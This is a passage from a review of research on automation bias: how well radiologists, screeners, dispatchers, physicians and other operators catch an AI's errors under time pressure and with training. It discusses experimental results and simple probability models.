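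Only the Skitka and Bernstein experiments tested both kinds of error on the same people. In both, people caught most of the misses and accepted most of the false alarms or wrong instructions. False alarms therefore seem harder to catch, but this conclusion is weaker because the radiologists had found the planted misses easy and the planted false alarms hard even without AI.

Even allowing for that, whether the AI's misses or its false alarms did more harm depends on how the harm is measured. At worst, misses (false "Normal" labels) raised the error rate by 30 percentage points and false alarms (false "Abnormal" labels) by 35, which is nearly the same. Relative to what the radiologists achieved alone, correct answers fell by less than a third with misses and by more than two thirds with false alarms. The order reverses for the odds of an error (the chance of an error divided by the chance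 of no error), which rose about 18-fold with misses and 6-fold with false alarms. A ranking that changes with the choice of scale shouldn't carry much weight, especially when it comes from five radiologists whose unaided error rate on the false-alarm images has a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 82%.

The airport screeners who looked for bombs in electronic devices did the opposite of the radiologists. They rejected most false alarms but overlooked most of the bombs that the software missed. One probable reason is that those bombs were hard to see, whereas the radiologists could see nearly all of the cancers. Another is that the radiologists had much better reason to believe an alarm, since about 84% of the alarms they saw were real, a far larger share than for the screeners.

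The two errors also have different consequences. Several of the radiologists who looked for aneurysms told Kim and colleagues that missing one was worse than raising a false alarm. Two said they would feel legally obliged to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. Someone counting follow-up scans couldn't tell a radiologist who noticed the AI's error but followed it up anyway from one who believed the AI.

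The experiments therefore don't show that either error is harder to catch in general. They suggest that people who examine every case themselves catch misses fairly well when the target is easy to see and badly when it is hard to see. None of the medical experiments tested operators who see only what the AI flags and so can't catch its misses.

### How far planted errors resemble real ones

Researchers need enough AI errors to measure how often people catch them, so they plant many more than an operator would normally see. The AI was wrong on 13% of Bernstein's images, 30% of Dratsch's second set and half of Kim's scans. Targets are also unusually common in these studies. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, treated this as a possible source of bias and set out to study how a set of mammograms with 50% cancers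 affects readers.

AI misses would probably be much rarer in real breast screening than in the X-ray experiment, where radiologists met a planted miss in about every 22 images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with about 106,000 women. Among those whose mammograms were read with AI, there were roughly 8 cancers per 1,000 women, including cancers that surfaced between screenings. At that rate, an AI with 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity, the figures that Bernstein and colleagues give for chest X-ray systems, would miss about one cancer per 1,000 women. It would also raise about 109 false alarms for every 7 true ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real.

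These differences probably affect the two errors in opposite ways. Operators accept fewer alarms when fewer of them are real, so the experiments may exaggerate how readily people accept false alarms at work. Misses are so rare at work that an operator could go weeks without meeting one and might stop looking for them, so the experiments may overstate how well people catch them. But participants may also take less care than they would at work, because they know that no patient will suffer from a mistake.

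Researchers also choose where an invented AI errs. Bernstein's team planted misses on cancers that radiologists almost always found without help, but the mammography software in Alberdi's experiment missed cancers that unaided readers found only 46% of the time. If real systems tend to miss the same faint tumours that people miss, planted errors make human review look more effective than it is.

A real AI sometimes errs on cases that aren't especially hard for people. Rainey's participants, working alone, were right more often on the images the AI got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%), and Morey's nurses easily judged some patients whom the algorithm misjudged. Human review can help most in such cases, provided that people form their own judgment and then keep to it.

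Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weakly designed ones and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems fair for the exact percentages, but doubting the effect itself would be too cautious. The effect appears in every experiment here that has an unaided comparison, though only faintly in Rainey's. In one trial, it appeared even among physicians who had received AI training.

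Using AI can improve results overall even when people catch few of its errors. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists, and both methods cleared the same share of healthy women. The planted-error experiments describe cases where the advice is wrong, but an organisation deciding whether to use an AI also has to count the far more numerous cases where it is right.

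## What does time pressure change?

An operator with only a few seconds has less evidence of their own, so they should give the AI's answer more weight. We can calculate how much more with a simple model.

The model treats a decision as a running total. While a screener looks at an X-ray image, each thing they notice counts towards one answer or the other, and they answer when the total is high enough or time runs out. A convenient unit for the total is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Log-odds of 0 mean that both answers are equally likely, and independent pieces of evidence add up:

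log-odds now = log-odds beforehand + evidence from the AI + evidence from the operator's own look

Suppose "weapon" and "no weapon" are equally likely beforehand and the AI is right nine times in ten, whichever answer it gives. Its advice then adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the log-odds of its answer. If the advice is wrong and the evidence moves the operator's log-odds towards the right answer by 0.5 a second, the operator needs 4.4 seconds to get back to even odds. After two seconds, they should still think it 77% likely that the AI is right.

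| How often the AI is right | What its advice adds | Time to overturn it at 0.5 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times in 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 s |
| 9 times in 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 s |
| 99 times in 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 s |

A deadline therefore does the most harm when the AI is wrong. An operator who wants to be 95% sure before answering needs 5.9 seconds without advice. With advice from the AI that is right nine times in ten, the operator needs 1.5 seconds if the advice is correct and 10.3 seconds if it is wrong. A six-second limit would leave too little time to reject wrong advice, even though it leaves plenty to confirm correct advice.

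The rate of 0.5 a second is invented, and real evidence arrives unevenly. A screener who spots the barrel of a gun has immediately seen enough to decide, but another minute spent looking at a laptop with a bomb inside may reveal nothing more.

Even odds are also unrealistic for rare targets. In the scanner example, where 1 item in 1,000 is a target, the log-odds of a target start at −6.9. An alarm raises them to −4.0, so the operator needs another 8 seconds of evidence that the alarm is right before a target is as likely as not. If the scanner stays silent, the log-odds fall to −9.2, and the operator would need more than 18 seconds to find a missed target. So when targets are rare, time pressure favours the answer "nothing there" even when the AI raises an alarm, and operators dismiss true alarms as well as failing to catch misses.

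### When it makes sense to defer

With three seconds to look, the operator in the even-odds example would be right about 82% of the time alone. The AI is right 90% of the time, so the operator does better by following it. This is not automation bias, because the operator gives the advice no more weight than its accuracy justifies. But an operator who always follows the AI never catches its errors. If the organisation put a person there to catch them, a three-second limit defeats that purpose even when the person behaves sensibly.

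Deferring is a mistake when the operator has reason to think the AI's usual accuracy doesn't apply. "Nine times in ten" is an average over many cases, and the AI may do much worse on blurred images or on a kind of object it has rarely met. Deferring also makes less sense if the AI's advice is based on the same misleading clue the operator has already noticed, because counting the clue twice makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. Operators should switch answers at even odds only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. An operator who can hold a bag back for a closer look should often do that instead of deciding by the deadline.

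### Do people follow the AI more when they hurry?

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology staff, nearly all pathologists. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

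The researchers measured how far each person's second estimate moved from their first, as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the AI's, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full distance). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference was statistically significant, but some of it may be an artefact, because the measure also counts changes away from the AI's estimate, and people's estimates probably vary more when they hurry. A second analysis that took direction into account gave a similar result. With the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the person's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

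It is much less clear that the countdown made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common DNA test. Wrong advice overturned a correct answer in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. (These are shares of all answers, including those where the AI was right, so they don't show how often wrong advice misled people.)

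The final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 hurried cases and 19.4 points in the unhurried ones. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But they didn't test the difference, and the errors varied so widely within each group that chance could easily explain it.

Overall, the AI reduced the average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The AI seems to have prevented most of the harm from the countdown, but the study was too small to confirm that.

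*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used a larger sample and a different kind of pressure. Its 129 participants, recruited online, saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether both photos showed the same person. After the photos had disappeared and the participants had answered, they saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

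Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after two seconds of viewing, 17.0% after five and 14.8% after ten. The paper's title attributes this to greater reliance, but people's first answers were also less accurate when they had seen the faces for less time. The averages in the paper imply that roughly 37% of first answers were wrong after two seconds, 35% after five and 32% after ten. At each viewing time, the number of changed answers was a little under half the number of wrong first answers. So people may have deferred to the AI about as readily at every viewing time, but had more wrong answers to change when they had less time. Hua and colleagues also raise this explanation.

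Participants should have deferred to the system far more often, according to the log-odds calculation. The system's advice was right 92.3% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 2.5. When participants called their first answer "definitely" right, it was right only 74% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 1.0. They would have scored 92.3% by copying every verdict, but they scored only 78% to 80% with the system's help.

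The system gave a wrong verdict on only two pairs at each speed. On those pairs, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level when people had two seconds to view them, 45% when they had five and 31% when they had ten. Time pressure may explain the difference, but it was not significant with so few system errors. People's confidence in their own answer made a clearer difference. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer on 33% of the trials where they had guessed and 7% of those where they had felt certain. The rates were almost the same when the system was right, at 30% and 7%.

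An earlier experiment by the same team, with faces that turned out to be too easy, showed the same pattern but no significant effects.

Other researchers have reported a clearer increase in dependence on automation. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants used an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated drone task. Those short of time depended on the aid more, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and made them worse when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* explains such a gain in work by Rice and Keller. Given enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied with it and did as well as the aid or better.

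Time pressure can also affect how often people ask automation for help. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that participants planning simulated missile strikes used the automation more often when time was short, though their way of solving the problem did not change significantly.

### Hurried searchers miss more targets

One experiment found that people did not depend more on an aid when they had less time. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to find a gun or knife in an X-ray image of a bag. Participants had to move a small window over the image with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the image each person examined. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time gave its verdict before the image appeared.

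The shorter time limit reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, and the aid did not lessen the drop. Participants were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

Rieger and colleagues note that earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, and that their own aid was only moderately reliable and their task fairly easy. Both points fit the running-total model, in which a deadline should make people depend on an aid only if it is better than what they can find out for themselves in the time available. These participants had little to gain from their aid, far less than those in the face experiment.

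With five seconds instead of ten, participants' miss rate for weapons was 9.4 percentage points higher, but their false alarm rate was only 4.0 points higher. They were worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones and needed more evidence before saying "target". On harmless bags, they stopped searching after looking at less of the image. Some of the extra misses come from the scoring, because an answer not given in time counted as "no target".

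Hurried participants also missed more weapons in unexpected places. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. The five-second group was 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, but location made no difference to the ten-second group's accuracy.

These results suggest that time pressure may make people less likely to catch an AI's misses. Someone who stops searching early concludes that nothing is there, and the lack of an alarm points to the same answer. The experiment couldn't measure the combined effect because the aid missed only one weapon in each block of 60 images.

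Rieger and Manzey studied a simulated medical search in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. Hua and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment. In their account, a highly reliable aid reduced the harm from time pressure, and hurried people who had the aid searched less of the image. Searching less saves time when the aid is right, but it leaves less chance of noticing a target the aid has missed.

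All of these experiments applied time pressure to each case separately. Rosbach and colleagues, discussing their own countdown, note that a pathologist's time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting. A person with a queue can spend longer on a doubtful case and less on the others, which none of the participants could do.

### Why faster alerts did not help emergency dispatchers

When someone's heart stops, the caller needs to start chest compressions at once, so the emergency dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of AI alerts for this task at Copenhagen's emergency call centre, where the dispatchers were nurses and paramedics.

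A machine-learning model listened to the calls and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. Whenever the model suspected an arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or kept it hidden. Across all 169,049 calls that the model processed, it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Among the calls in the trial that turned out to be cardiac arrests, the results were:

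| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time until the model suspected it | 1.39 min | 1.33 min |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher started instructions for compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The model detected the arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatchers did, but dispatchers who saw its alerts recognised the arrest no sooner than those who didn't. The differences between the groups could all be due to chance.

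One likely reason is that cardiac arrests made up only about 0.7% of all calls, so just 17.8% of the alerts were for real arrests. Under the protocol, dispatchers who heeded an alert were to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately. A dispatcher who kept listening until the caller's answers confirmed or ruled out an arrest would have used up the model's 20-second lead. An early alert saves time only if the operator acts on it before checking it, and dispatchers had good reason to check these alerts.

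Dispatchers also had little to check an alert against. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool gave no explanation of how it reached its prediction. Dispatchers couldn't see which words had triggered an alert and could only continue the call. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have trained dispatchers more on the alerts.

The trial's design also made a benefit hard to detect. It included only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in those calls. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but only 9.5 were possible. A rough 95% confidence interval for the actual difference runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alerts may have helped somewhat. The same dispatchers also handled calls both with and without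 alerts, and what they learned from the alerts may have made them better at the other calls.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests in the trial. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac arrest response, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. This would have increased emergency ambulance dispatches by 2.7%.

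The trial covered only flagged calls, so it can't show whether dispatchers relied on the absence of an alert in the 15% of arrests that the model missed. They had little reason to rely on it, because overloaded servers kept the model from processing about a quarter of the centre's calls, and dispatchers who saw no alert didn't know whether the model was running. With a more dependable system, they might be more likely to assume that no alert means no arrest.

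The later literature on dispatch largely leaves open how dispatchers respond to AI alerts. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from late 2025, reports that dispatchers fail to recognise up to 25% of cardiac arrests during the initial call and describes clear potential for machine learning. It cites an analysis of 108,607 past calls in Copenhagen, which can show how many arrests a model would have flagged but not what dispatchers would have done with the alerts. The gap is common in medicine. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that most measured short-term task performance, while relatively few examined patient outcomes.

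## What does a person need in order to notice that the AI is wrong?

An operator can catch more of an AI's errors by getting better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, or by becoming more suspicious of every output. Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to oversight, and in its terms better discrimination is a higher d′ for the AI's errors and greater suspicion is a lower threshold for reporting one.

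Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. On the usual assumption of equal bell curves, three operators might do as follows:

| Operator | d′ for the AI's errors | Errors caught (of 50) | Right recommendations rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1 | 13 | 48 |
| Equally skilled but suspicious | 1 | 34 | 285 |
| Better at spotting errors | 2 | 34 | 61 |

The last two operators would look equally good if we counted only the errors they caught. Telling staff to be more critical of the AI may only turn the trusting operator into the suspicious one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, warns that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount an AI's outputs too heavily. The extra errors then harm the organisation that uses the AI, and may also harm the people it makes decisions about.

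Raising d′ is harder, and depends on several things at once.

### Something to check the output against

An operator who sees only the word "alarm" may know how often alarms are right but can't tell which ones are wrong, so their sensitivity (d′) to the AI's errors is 0. To do better, they need evidence that can look different when the AI is wrong.

A second source of information helps an operator notice the AI's errors only to the extent that it is wrong in different cases from the AI. If an AI and a second sensor are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1% of cases. But if glare misleads both, they may both be wrong in as many as 10% of cases, and in those cases their agreement will falsely reassure the operator.

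The operator needs to reach a judgment in a different way from the AI, but doesn't always need different data. Rainey's radiographers looked at the same X-rays as the AI and, working alone, did better on the ones it misread than on the ones it read correctly. The AI's own supporting material doesn't give the operator a different way to judge. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* opens with an imaginary forensic analyst who accepts a suggested match because the highlighted evidence looks convincing and the confidence score is high. The system that suggested the match also chose the highlights and calculated the score, so both may well look good even when the match is wrong.

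Good evidence isn't sufficient, though. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions.

### Skill at the task itself

The operator must also be able to interpret the evidence. Experience helped the mammogram readers most when the AI was wrong. Airport screeners could hardly make out bombs inside laptops, with or without software, and overlooked them.

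Being good at the task doesn't keep a person's standard of evidence steady. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports an experiment in which 290 people recruited online judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI, and others received AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. The recommendations made no significant difference to d′, which measures how well people distinguished sets with the theme from sets without it, but they lowered the threshold, so people accepted a theme on weaker evidence. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their threshold was no different.

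The paper concludes that experts are just as susceptible to this shift as novices, but the reported result is only that knowledge had no effect on the threshold overall. The conclusion would require evidence that recommendations moved the thresholds of knowledgeable and less knowledgeable people equally far. The "experts" were also members of the public who happened to know more, and d′ here measures how well people found themes, not how well they found the AI's errors. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a skilled person will demand as much evidence after the AI has answered as before.

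### Knowing how often the AI fails, and on what

An operator who knows the base rates and the AI's track record can judge how much contrary evidence to require before overruling it. Knowing the pattern of its failures is even more useful, because the operator then knows where to look for errors.

Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and 40 of them fall on 100 blurred images. An operator who has time for 100 careful checks and knows only the 5% average would pick images at random and come across about five errors, while one who knows about the blur would check the blurred images and come across 40. The AI is wrong on about 1% of the other 900 images, so leaving them unchecked is reasonable.

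Some of the airport screeners may have used knowledge of the AI's weaknesses when a false frame always meant a weapon elsewhere in the bag. This knowledge can go out of date, because an update that fixes the blurred images may create a new weakness that nobody on the shift has seen.

### Attention when failures are rare

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to steer a cursor, manage fuel and monitor automation meant to detect engine faults. The automation caught a constant share of the faults for some participants, while for others it switched every ten minutes between catching 87.5% and 56.25% of them. Participants whose automation had constant reliability noticed about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose automation varied.

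So a system that performs consistently seems to make people less watchful, even if it is often wrong. The other tasks mattered too, because people who only monitored the automation caught nearly all its failures. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, later objected to the word "complacency" because someone with three jobs has to look away from each of them some of the time. A missed fault shows poor monitoring only if we know how often a sensible person would have looked.

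Even the better automation in this experiment missed about two faults every ten minutes, far more than most operators would ever meet. Research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are scarcer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1 in 100 did.

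In the earlier scanner example, only about 1 in 9,500 items that raise no alarm contains a target. Wolfe's figures can't simply be extended to targets that rare, but there's no reason to expect a lower miss rate.

In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that people who missed more rare targets also raised fewer false alarms. This points mostly to a shift in threshold. The searchers could still tell a tool from other objects, but they had come to demand more evidence before reporting one, and they gave up sooner. This is a fairly sensible way to limit total errors when targets are rare, but it works poorly when the job's only purpose is to find those targets.

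### Looking without seeing

An operator can look straight at evidence that the AI is wrong and still not notice it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan and asked 24 radiologists to search for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. Twenty of them didn't report the gorilla, although it was many times larger than a typical nodule. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it.

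That experiment didn't involve AI, and radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found something similar with an automated aid. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system while the aid diagnosed its faults, and eventually the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Some people followed it because they hadn't checked all the relevant readings. Others followed it even though they had called up every reading they needed. Some of this second group seem to have noticed that the readings conflicted with the diagnosis and explained the conflict away, while others seem not to have taken it in.

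An activity log can record that the operator opened the radar picture before accepting the alarm, but not whether the operator compared the two, so it doesn't prove that the operator reviewed the alarm. Requiring operators to open more windows would help those who skip the check, but not those who look at the information without noticing that it conflicts with the alarm.

### Readiness to say "I don't know"

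Someone who is unsure can often hold a bag, ask a colleague or order another scan, but they first have to recognise that they are unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to recognise this. In five online experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their language model nearly always got wrong.

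In the first experiment, people withheld an answer to 36% of questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. A repeat gave 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested what happened when people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining:

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
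|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Stakes repeated at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice appeared without a request | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without the AI and 76 with it, but people with the AI were right about a third as often as people without it. Some must have given up answers they would have got right, because wrong advice could not have lowered the number of correct answers if people had followed it only when they didn't know the answer.

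Money made people more careful but didn't restore their willingness to decline. Based on the figures in the table, when the rules appeared at every question, people with AI lost an average of about six cents per question, while people without it lost about half a cent.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to advice this poor can't be sensible delegation. But the participants didn't know that the questions were a trap, and anyone who had usually found chatbots right had reason to expect a right answer here. The experiments show that people didn't detect bad advice and stopped treating their own ignorance as a reason to hold back. As the researchers acknowledge, we still don't know how much less often people would decline to answer if the AI were usually right. The questions were also film trivia, so the results may not apply to control rooms.

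Self-confidence protects people against the AI's errors only if they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In Hua's face-matching experiment, people who felt certain resisted both correct and incorrect advice.

### Learning from outcomes

An operator could in principle discover an AI's weaknesses by seeing how its recommendations turn out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians unusually good conditions for this. The 105 physicians in their first experiment treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

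The AI's labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. Yet physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and only 56% of the "low" ones. They later rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where 50 was correct, and averaged 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. They rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who rated it less reliable didn't follow the labels significantly less.

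Part of the trouble is that the physicians' treatment choices limited what they could learn. The average physician treated 89% of the "high" patients, leaving only about three of the 30 untreated, too few to show how patients fared without the drug. In the "low" group, about 13 went untreated, and the average rating was almost exactly right.

That can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. Physicians treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, so they saw many untreated "low" patients recover. They still rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the "high" group and 47 for the "low" group, when both ratings should have been zero. These overestimates can't all be attributed to the AI, since people often credit useless treatments when most patients get better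 anyway. The gap of about 20 points between the groups is better evidence of the label's influence.

Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them the AI was untested, and doctors learn to respect established classifications. Their medical training gave them nothing specific to check the labels against, which shows how narrow the relevant skill can be. But deference explains their treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which came after 60 outcomes that didn't support the labels.

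Most operators get worse feedback than this. A screener who opens a flagged bag learns at once whether the alarm was false, but usually learns nothing about the flagged bags they let through unopened or the bags that never raised an alarm. Operators therefore learn a good deal from experience about the false alarms they check, but very little about the true alarms they reject or the targets the AI misses.

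### What Petrov knew in 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at its command centre, judged the warning false and did not pass it on as an attack. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. Oko was not AI in today's sense, but Petrov faced the same problem as a person who has to judge whether an AI's warning is wrong.

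Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve many missiles, so five made little sense. He was an engineer who knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. He also found it suspicious that the warning had passed the system's internal checks so quickly. Ground-based radar showed no missiles either.

Only the radar gave a separate measurement of the sky, and it was the slowest to become useful. Radar of that kind can't detect missiles below the horizon, so missiles from America would have taken some time to appear, and the lack of radar detections in the first minutes proved little. At first Petrov had to rely mostly on his knowledge of what an attack would look like and how such a warning system might fail.

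A calculation with invented numbers shows how much he could conclude from that. If the chance of an attack on any night was 1 in 100,000 and Oko raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, about 1% of its alarms would be real. If a real attack was also one-tenth as likely as a malfunction to appear as just five missiles, the chance that this alarm was real falls to 0.1%. But the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very tense. If the chance of an attack that night was instead 1 in 1,000, the same calculation gives a 9% chance that the missiles were real.

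Petrov had no way to know these numbers. He didn't know about the sunlight, how often such a new system would fail, or whether the Americans might start a war with a small strike. He later said that he had never been sure and had put the odds at about even.

Petrov's case shows that a person can overrule a warning system within minutes by using knowledge the system lacks, but not how reliably people do this. We know his reasons mainly from interviews he gave years later, when he knew the alarm had been false, and the case is famous because he was right. An officer who distrusted every alarm would have done the same thing that night, but would also have dismissed a real attack. Distinguishing good judgment from blanket distrust would take a record of both true and false alarms, and no one has such a record for nuclear war.

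## Can operators be trained to question AI output?

Petrov doubted the warning partly because he was an engineer and knew that the system was new. Most operators know much less about the systems they work with, and organisations usually try to make up for this with training. Some organisations only warn operators that the AI makes mistakes, others teach them how AI works, and a few let them practise on examples of its mistakes. The training should make operators better at telling the AI's wrong answers from its right ones, not just more suspicious.

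### Warnings and instruction

The cheapest kind of training is a short warning. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments. Students and people recruited online sorted pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether a sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same kind, with a fairly close 60–40 split between the two colours. Participants then sorted another 25 samples without the AI. This is how often they gave a wrong answer on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

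| Experiment | What people heard beforehand | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about errors | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
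| 3 | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who heard that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made less than half as many errors as people who heard nothing. The equivalent wording, "80% correct", seemed to help less, but the difference could be due to chance, and earlier work by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, found no difference.

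The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and people who received the warning made about eight times as many errors as people who worked alone.

Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's biases. After the AI was turned off, unwarned people did significantly worse than people who had never used it, while warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so this conclusion is weakly supported.

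The second and third experiments also compared an AI that wrongly called samples positive with one that wrongly called them negative. In the second experiment, unwarned people gave wrong answers on 35% of the false positives and 24% of the false negatives, compared with 15% and 19% for warned people. The type of error made no statistically significant difference in either experiment and didn't change how well the warning worked. Overall, people made somewhat more errors with false positives in both experiments. With only 40 to 50 people in each group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The AI labeled every target it missed "negative", so the experiments didn't test misses where the AI gives no output.

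It is unclear whether the warnings made people more discerning or only more suspicious. Warned and unwarned people did equally well when the AI was right, but the task was so easy that someone who ignored the AI would also have done well. In a harder task, suspicion could lead people to reject correct AI output. Vicente and Matute mention work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair. None of the three experiments had a time limit.

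Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, whose students had followed most of a flight aid's wrong instructions, had already tried more thorough training. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), students who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer commission errors, but no fewer omission errors. One possible reason is that a recommendation reminds people of the lesson, whereas nothing reminds them when the aid gives no alert. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), the researchers tried such training with professional aircrews and found no effect. Both studies used simulated flights, in which events kept coming while people decided, but neither isolated the effect of time pressure.

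A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That seems right for instruction alone, though a course that only halved the errors might still be worth its cost.

### A course on how AI works

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a much longer course. They had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and had learned what these models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. In the trial, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate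 errors in three of the six cases.

Assessors who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. Physicians with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

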